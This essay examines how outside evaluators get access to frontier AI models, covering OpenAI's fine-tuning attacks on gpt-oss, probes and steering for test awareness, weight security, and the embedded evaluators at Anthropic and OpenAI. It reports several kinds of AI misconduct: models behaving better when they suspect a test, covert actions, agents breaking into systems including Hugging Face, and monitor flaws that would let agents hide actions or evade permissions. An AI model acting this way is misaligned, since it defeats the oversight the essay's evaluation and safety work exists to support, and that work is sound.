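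Che and colleagues argue for this in a 2025 paper, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Tampering here means changing a model's weights or activations, not just its prompts. They argue that evaluators will never think of every prompt an attacker might try, and that tampering gives a more cautious estimate of what the untried prompts could bring out. The argument matters most for models whose weights an attacker could plausibly get. If a model is well guarded and the public can only prompt it, a tampering test may overstate the present danger.

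### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, because the company could not recall the model or add protections once people had downloaded it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this work at OpenAI and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

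The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, teaching it to browse the web well and giving it specialist questions. They trained another for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

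One biology test shows why fine-tuning matters. The test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, because OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It also scored lower on the hacking puzzles. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, though leading models did the following year.

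OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3). The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but on most of the tests, one of the other three came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological risk from open models without greatly advancing their capabilities, and this contributed to its decision to go ahead.

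OpenAI did not fine-tune the three rival models, so it underestimated their worst case and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But its training sets for gpt-oss were fairly small and its supporting software simple, and it did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts it had filtered out of the original training data. A real attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of them can reach a dangerous level without any single one looking reckless.

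### Reviewing the method and running it

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine this method before the release: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received details of the training data and a draft of the paper, and had an hour to question its authors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

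The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. METR (2025) had noted that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA, so a flaw in that test could have changed the overall judgement. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test and reran all the models on it. It also trained gpt-oss on procedures that o3 had inserted errors into, and built a similar test from procedures that were not available online. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts, so the review made OpenAI's conclusion more credible.

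The reviewers had less success finding out what would have counted as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and asked again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR counted eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, one fewer than OpenAI did.

OpenAI set narrow terms for the review. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR was under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a remark about differences between the draft paper and the published one, but did not change its conclusions.

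A reviewer can point out a missing experiment but cannot run it to see the result. If a reviewer suspects that OpenAI stopped training while the model's scores were still rising, the reviewer can recommend a longer run, but OpenAI can decline. An evaluator with the right to fine-tune could continue the run, or try a method that nobody at OpenAI had considered. SecureBio's access fell between the two, because it tested a version that OpenAI had already fine-tuned and so had a say in the testing but not in the training. OpenAI recognises the difference between reviewing and testing, since it lists methodology reviews separately from independent evaluations.

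From 5 August, anyone with the skill and money could repeat the experiment on gpt-oss, but that was too late to influence the release. Outsiders can do the same with a closed model only if its developer lets them.

Fine-tuning rights might reveal more about a developer's commitment than ordinary capability tests, which may find a dangerous ability in a careful developer's model as easily as in a careless one's. A developer that put little effort into its own worst-case test has more to fear from an outsider's attempt than one that tried hard, because the outsider might get a far higher score. An outside review of the developer's method exposes a weak effort less reliably, because the developer chooses which recommendations to follow.

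### Reading and steering a model's internals

Fine-tuning helps show what someone could make a model do, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the model is concealing something, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Evaluators want to see the model's activations to check for that.

One common method starts with pairs of prompts that are alike except that one looks like a test and the other like ordinary use. The researcher runs the model on both sets, averages the activations for each, and subtracts:

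v = average activations on test-like prompts − average activations on realistic prompts

The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. With a *probe*, the researcher can measure how strongly the activations in a new conversation point along v, and so estimate whether the model is representing the situation as a test. The researcher can also *steer* the model by subtracting some of v from its activations while it is running, which should weaken that representation. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

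On 20 May 2026, Apollo Research published *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art*, written with the auditing institute AVERI. The paper argues that outside evaluators need these tools. Its main example is Anthropic's own testing of Claude Mythos Preview. In 0.8 per cent of cases the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but Anthropic's probes and related tools found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent. If the two groups do not overlap, someone reading only the traces would have found about one in nine of these cases. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6 away from recognising tests, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

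Apollo Research had found a larger effect in a project with OpenAI, by editing the reasoning traces of o3. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through and letting it continue, which an evaluator could not have done with an ordinary API.

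A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so Apollo Research asks developers to give evaluators access to activations as well as raw traces, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. More generally, they should have the same kinds of access that the developer's internal testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

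The last demand is the most persuasive. If Anthropic needed steering to learn how Mythos Preview behaves when it does not suspect a test, an outsider without steering cannot repeat or challenge that result. The evidence does not fully support the broader claim that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The probes detected it in a small minority of cases, though they may have missed others. Apollo Research's business is also this kind of testing, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

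These tools can also mislead. A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies tests, such as stilted wording. Steering may worsen a model's behaviour by disrupting the network rather than by stopping the model from recognising the test. Researchers can check for this by subtracting a random direction of the same size and seeing whether behaviour worsens as much. Apollo Research says it is harder to train away the signal in a model's activations than to change what the model writes. That is plausible, but if a developer trained a model to satisfy a particular probe, that probe might well become useless.

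### What closed developers have granted

As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed model. Anthropic itself ran the experiments on Mythos Preview, so they were not outside testing.

OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it announced agreements with four outside organisations. One is Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, cites Goodfire as saying that its researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's software to analyse models as they train, with access to internal signals from the training. They will look for known risks and for unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring may have missed.

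Goodfire's work with OpenAI is white-box work by an outside firm, but its purpose differs from an audit's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Researchers who find a problem during training can help correct it before the model is finished, so the arrangement may improve safety more than a critical report after release would. The public will learn less from it, because OpenAI will hear most findings first and may be the only one to hear some.

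Goodfire also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. According to IT之家, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its valuation in February 2026. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. A supplier that hopes to sell to every developer would probably avoid embarrassing one of them, though it would also suffer if customers found out it had missed something serious.

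In the signalling model, Goodfire's access therefore carries little risk of damaging publicity for OpenAI, because a private report would harm it much less than a public one. A developer that cared only about building reliable products would also want Goodfire's help. The agreement is good evidence that OpenAI values interpretability, but weak evidence that it would accept damaging publicity for the sake of safety.

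Another participant, Apollo Research, has wider rights to publish but a different kind of access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning records with the available reasoning traces, and the ability to prompt checkpoints, but not weights or fine-tuning. Apollo Research gained substantial access in six months, but apparently not some of the main things it had asked for in May. Government institutes may have permissions that neither side has announced.

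### Protecting the weights

Developers have a serious reason for caution, because anyone who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without paying, remove its safeguards and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Even without the weights, someone who learns a model's architecture and training methods may be able to build a similar one.

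Hurel and colleagues sorted these dangers into an Access–Risk Matrix, which they developed in three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI developers. The matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. The table shows part of it.

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Learning how to build a similar one | Altering the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
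|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative. They consider the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, the riskiest kind of access overall, because an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. But that danger depends on which copy of the model the evaluator changes. If the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, the public model doesn't change. The evaluator can do this without seeing the weights or the architecture. A developer that already sells fine-tuning to customers would find it hard to argue that giving it to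 a vetted evaluator is unsafe, although a stolen login to a model trained for harm would still be dangerous.

Letting evaluators read the internals is harder to secure, and there are three main remedies. The simplest is to bring evaluators to the developer. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. They had access to code, documents and some technical staff. Working on site under these conditions makes it difficult to copy files, but evaluators still remember what they have read, and developers worry that they will take ideas to rivals.

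A developer can instead build an interface that runs the evaluator's analysis beside the model and releases only the results. The analysis has to run there because an output limit strict enough to protect the weights also leaves little room for raw activations. For example, the weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB, so copying them through an interface that released at most 10 MiB a day would take about 17 years. The same limit would let an evaluator take away the raw activations for only about 50 tokens a day, counting one set of 2,880 numbers at each of the model's 36 layers and two bytes per number. A probe running beside the model could read the activations for millions of tokens and send out a single score for each conversation.

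With that arrangement, the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the right analysis on the right model. *Confidential computing* could reduce that need for trust. It uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, and that can issue a signed statement identifying the program they are running. The evaluator could confirm that the developer had not altered the test. With suitable records, the evaluator could also check that the tested weights were the ones customers later received, which would help with the problem of early checkpoints. The developer could confirm that the evaluator's program had no way to export the weights.

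*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combines these ideas. Confidential computing would protect the model, a standard interface would give evaluators the signals they need without the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. The proposal describes three setups, which differ in who is trusted to run each part, and recommends a small pilot facility. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the interface for evaluators still has to be built and tested.

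Of the three remedies, only the on-site room has a clear public record of use by outside evaluators at a leading developer. The published description of that pilot covers code and documents but not weights. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may provide the first practical experience of running an outsider's tools on a closed model's internals.

### When security no longer explains a refusal

Better security would change what outsiders can learn from a developer's decision. In the earlier example, handing over the weights cost a committed developer 150 and an uncommitted one 240. For each, 120 of that cost came mainly from the risk of theft. If a reputation for commitment is worth 100, both refuse. Both can blame security, so outsiders can't tell which of them has another reason.

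If a secure interface cuts the shared cost to 50, the totals fall to 80 and 170, so the committed developer agrees and the uncommitted one still refuses. Their costs still differ by 90, but that difference now leads them to different decisions.

If the value of that reputation is again spread evenly between 40 and 200 and an outsider starts at even odds, the results are as follows.

| | Weights handed over | Secure interface |
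|---|---|---|
| Committed developers that agree | 31% | 75% |
| Uncommitted developers that agree | 0% | 19% |
| Chance that a developer that agrees is committed | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that a developer that refuses is committed | 41% | 24% |

Agreeing becomes somewhat weaker evidence of commitment, because a few uncommitted developers can now agree too. But far more committed developers agree, and a refusal becomes much more suspicious. Outsiders learn more overall than they did when nearly every developer refused for the same respectable reason.

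Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer that cites security is sincere. A working interface that protected the weights would make the claim easier to test, because the developer would have to explain what danger remained.

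The security system could also weaken the signal if the developer controls what leaves it. A filter designed to stop weights from leaking could also block embarrassing results, and both types of developer would then agree to the access, as they did when the developer could veto publication. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring shows that this concern is realistic, because OpenAI could redact sensitive information from their public summary and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance on rules for what can leave, such as a limit on the amount of data, and preferably someone other than the developer would apply them.

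### Why open weights are a different case

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the deepest possible access to it. Goodfire needed no agreement with DeepSeek to study its reasoning model R1. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes how Goodfire trained *sparse autoencoders*, which are additional networks that break R1's activations down into simpler features, and published them for others to use. Outsiders could not have done this with OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models at the time.

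Open-weight developers give outsiders the deepest access to their models, but that doesn't make them the most committed to safety, because they have other reasons to publish. A free model can attract users, win over programmers or weaken a competitor that charges for its own. If these benefits exceed the costs of a release, a developer will publish whether or not it cares about safety, so outsiders learn about its business strategy but very little about its commitment to safety.

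Publishing the weights lets anybody look for faults in the model, so a developer with a badly flawed model might hesitate to do it. But nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer skipped a safety test, ignored its own staff or keeps a more dangerous model for internal use. Removable safeguards are also no longer much of an embarrassment, since people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace and colleagues note.

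An evaluator who examines a closed model before release may persuade the developer to delay it. Once the weights are public, the evaluator can only describe the danger, and an attacker can read the description and use the same weights. If a developer intends to publish the weights, the better evidence of its commitment to safety is whether it first tries seriously to make the model dangerous, lets outsiders try as well, and would cancel the release if they succeeded.

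For gpt-oss, OpenAI did the first and allowed a limited review instead of the second. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the third, because the fine-tuned model stayed below the High level and OpenAI did not tell its reviewers the threshold for that level. If OpenAI had given METR the threshold before running the tests, METR could at least have confirmed that OpenAI had not adjusted it to fit the results.

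## METR's employee-level access at Anthropic

An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have been able to look up the threshold that the company did not share with METR. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working at Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

### From single projects to a desk at the company

In 2024, a researcher at Redwood Research became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models for a project on scheming in Claude 3 Opus. The researcher took no equity and asked for as little pay as possible. The hope was that outsiders with this access could do safety research without coming under a developer's influence. Critics replied that anyone who wanted the access again would hesitate to criticise Anthropic. The arrangement also covered only the models, so it gave nobody a way to check whether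 the company kept its promises.

According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given METR some non-public access and computing credits, but at the time METR had no formal arrangements or commitments of future access.

METR began working more closely with Anthropic when it started reviewing the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees so that METR could check the argument (METR, 2025). METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

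In March 2026, after reading an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR called the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). That month, a METR employee also finished three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The next review was much less favourable. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

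After Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models in July, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that their original search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

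On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He promised to bring in outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman soon made a matching pledge for OpenAI. Later that month, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not say how to carry it out.

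### The dispute over publication

Amodei's promise was hard to turn into a contract. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still asking on 5 October for strict editorial control, more than three weeks after the essay. The talks also covered precautions against leaks to rivals, such as having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

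Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, while it would keep the right to approve reports by new firms. One of the sources agreed that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Although the sources are anonymous, the earlier demand is plausible because Reuters also saw a contract of the kind developers already use, which can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

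It is hard to write a rule that protects trade secrets without also hiding risks. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models with half the computing power. Its rivals would want to know how, but an evaluator would also need to know about it, because dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than the developer's spending on chips suggests.

In September, evaluators published an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have since signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. Employees may be reluctant to mention a skipped test in front of a manager, and a report that appears six months late cannot influence a release. Openness about redactions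 and limits lets readers know what the evaluators could not report or check.

### What METR can see and publish

The day after METR's proposal, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave the company's reasons for the arrangement. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's staff can instead see much of this information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

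The six have company hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

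Press accounts differ on how the terms treat customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. A Reuters story carried by NDTV describes all three as "off limits", which suggests that METR cannot see them. According to an earlier Reuters brief carried by CNA, Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged material and "certain" details of architecture from METR's reports. UA.News also reports that Anthropic can redact these kinds of material. Both descriptions could be true if Anthropic withholds most of this material from METR and can redact whatever METR learns anyway.

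The difference matters most for information about model architecture, which METR relied on in its spring exercise when deciding how far to trust reasoning traces. An embedded team without access to that information would have to take Anthropic's word on whether newer models can reason at length without writing their reasoning down. If Anthropic can only redact the information, METR can check for itself and publish its conclusion without the details.

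METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None reported |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

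Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

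Publication rights improve between the first and second tiers and then stay about the same. This is better for the public than requiring evaluators to accept tighter limits on publication in exchange for more access. But first-tier evaluators face the strictest control over what they publish, even though they see the least and so have the fewest secrets to leak. Anthropic says it wants to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with it. That is a reason to correct mistakes before publication, but Anthropic could do that with a right to comment and no veto.

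SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Checking such a review before publication is reasonable, since it could contain information useful to an attacker. But because Anthropic could block an unfavourable review, readers cannot treat a favourable one as independent confirmation. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic's announcement of the review is one safeguard, because outsiders would notice if the review never appeared, though they would be less likely to notice if a sentence had been softened.

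### What METR has published since

METR published two reviews of the August risk report in the three weeks after the announcement, but neither came from the new arrangement.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had engaged them before the announcement and could veto their review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says the review questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

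METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, along with a longer report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much deeper access for this work. Its staff examined internal data on training, computing and benchmark results, and interviewed employees, from 12 August to 29 October. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work began "well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The work's publication terms were also weaker than those of the third tier.

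| | 20 October review | 5 November review | Third-tier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Internal version of the risk report | Private version of the report, internal data, interviews | Internal tools and systems, contact with staff |
| What Anthropic could block | The whole review | Any non-public information | Information in narrowly defined categories |
| What METR could tell readers about redactions | That there were none | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether they mattered | Also whether METR disagrees with them |

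METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), had updated it since the previous report.

The longer report estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but METR got this figure from informal polls and interviews. Six months earlier, it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey. The benchmark results are better evidence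 because they do not depend on how productive people feel.

METR could not have measured this acceleration as well from outside, because its estimate drew on the scores of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still claim the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out.

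Readers cannot check much of this. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers. METR responded with a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. For example, METR reported seeing no significant bottlenecks to further progress, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of potential bottlenecks.

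The finding about the threshold was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, since it suggests the company was slow to recognise a warning sign under its own policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, went further and said that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. The speed of progress may have bothered Anthropic less. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. METR's harsher criticism came in May, before it had any of the new access.

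By 23 November, METR's *Updates* page listed neither a report from the embedded team nor METR's review of the summer break-ins, though METR does not list everything it publishes there. The team's first report will be the first public test of how narrow the redaction categories are. If Anthropic can again remove whatever might help a competitor, the new terms will have changed less than they appear to.

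### Six people, chosen by the company

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and that large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with documents, and said outsiders should treat the work as a pilot.

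Six people cannot read everything, but they can still find a common problem. Suppose a company files 2,000 internal incident reports a year and the team has time to read 200, picked at random. If 20 of the reports show staff breaking the same rule, the team has about an 88 per cent chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). If only one report does, the chance is 10 per cent. A small team can therefore check whether a company usually follows its rules, but it may easily miss a single serious breach unless an employee mentions it. This is why private interviews matter so much, and why the team needs to pick its own sample.

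Another objection is that Anthropic chose its evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. METR has some protection from this pressure because it is funded by donations, accepts no payment for evaluations, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic also chose METR only months after METR had publicly found one of Anthropic's reports inadequate, which suggests that Anthropic did not want a docile evaluator.

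But METR still depends on developers for access, which donations can't secure. After investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings. Even a well-funded evaluator with good intentions may hold back a little to avoid losing access to this developer or others. A public body that assigned evaluators to companies could reduce this pressure, because developers could no longer replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

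The comparison with banks is also weak because a bank cannot make its examiners leave, while Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can presumably ask it to go. Doing so quietly would be harder for Anthropic than it would have been for the companies in METR's spring exercise, because Anthropic has announced the team's presence and size. It could more easily let METR's access weaken, for instance by answering questions slowly or moving sensitive discussions elsewhere. METR has said its report will describe the scope of its access and other limits on its work, so readers should learn of such problems if METR notices them.

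### What the access signals

In the earlier signalling example, a committed developer lost 70 by granting employee-level access and an uncommitted one lost 160, so only the committed developer granted it in return for a reputation worth 100. Anthropic's terms are closer to this example than METR's earlier arrangements were, because they combine deep access with a right to publish.

The shared burden includes equipment, office space, staff time and the risk of leaks. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Keeping the team on Anthropic's hardware should reduce the risk of leaks.

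The exposure cost depends on how much damage a bad report can do after redaction. Suppose a developer removes the details of a damaging finding, and the evaluator says publicly that the redaction was unjustified and hid something important. If the disputed redaction reduces the loss from 200 to 120, while the shared cost stays at 40 and the chances of a damaging report at 0.15 and 0.60, the totals are 40 + 0.15 × 120 = 58 for the committed developer and 40 + 0.60 × 120 = 112 for the uncommitted one. Only the committed developer still grants access. If the evaluator had to stay silent about the redaction, the loss might fall to 50, and both developers would grant access, with totals of 47.5 and 70. METR's right to dispute redactions therefore matters a great deal, even though METR cannot force Anthropic to restore the removed text.

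An uncommitted developer could also admit evaluators and plan to dismiss them at the first sign of trouble. Suppose this would prevent publication of the finding but cause embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 50. The developer's expected total loss would be only 70, so it would grant access. To deter it, the loss from dismissing the evaluators would have to exceed 100. A developer could rule out this strategy by agreeing that evaluators may publish what they have already learned even after their access ends. Setting a fixed term for their access would also help.

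Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, which complicates the inference about its commitment to safety. A reputation for safety may be worth more to a company just before a share sale. If that raised the reputation's value from 100 to 200 and changed nothing else, even the uncommitted developer would accept a cost of 160. But a damaging report also does more harm to a company seeking investors. If the loss from such a report doubled too, to 400, granting access would cost the committed developer 100 and the uncommitted one 280, so only the committed developer would grant it. Outsiders will learn more after the sale, from whether Anthropic keeps the six evaluators and on what terms.

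## OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, the day Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in outside evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms give outsiders longer and broader access than OpenAI's earlier on-site reviews did, but less than METR has at Anthropic and less than Altman promised.

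### Before the agreements

Outside investigators had already worked in OpenAI's offices that summer. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit came to investigate. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wider permissions would not have solved this problem, because the investigators could not read everything they already had.

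In their separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, CNA reports, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The two outside reviewers had access to code and found these serious faults in three weeks. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not checked the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, so readers could not judge the faults for themselves.

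On 22 September, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that the principles are based on *safety claims*, specific assertions about a model that can be tested with evidence. A *safety case* combines these claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI wanted several assessors to check different parts of these arguments, including whether staff had followed the conditions in them and whether training rewarded deception.

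The principles also give developers time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The delay is sensible for a security hole, which an attacker could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own rules, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The NPR story does not give OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, and the worry it reports is about the programme, not why the three lost their jobs, so the dismissals are weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions. The dismissals may still make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

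### What each evaluator will examine

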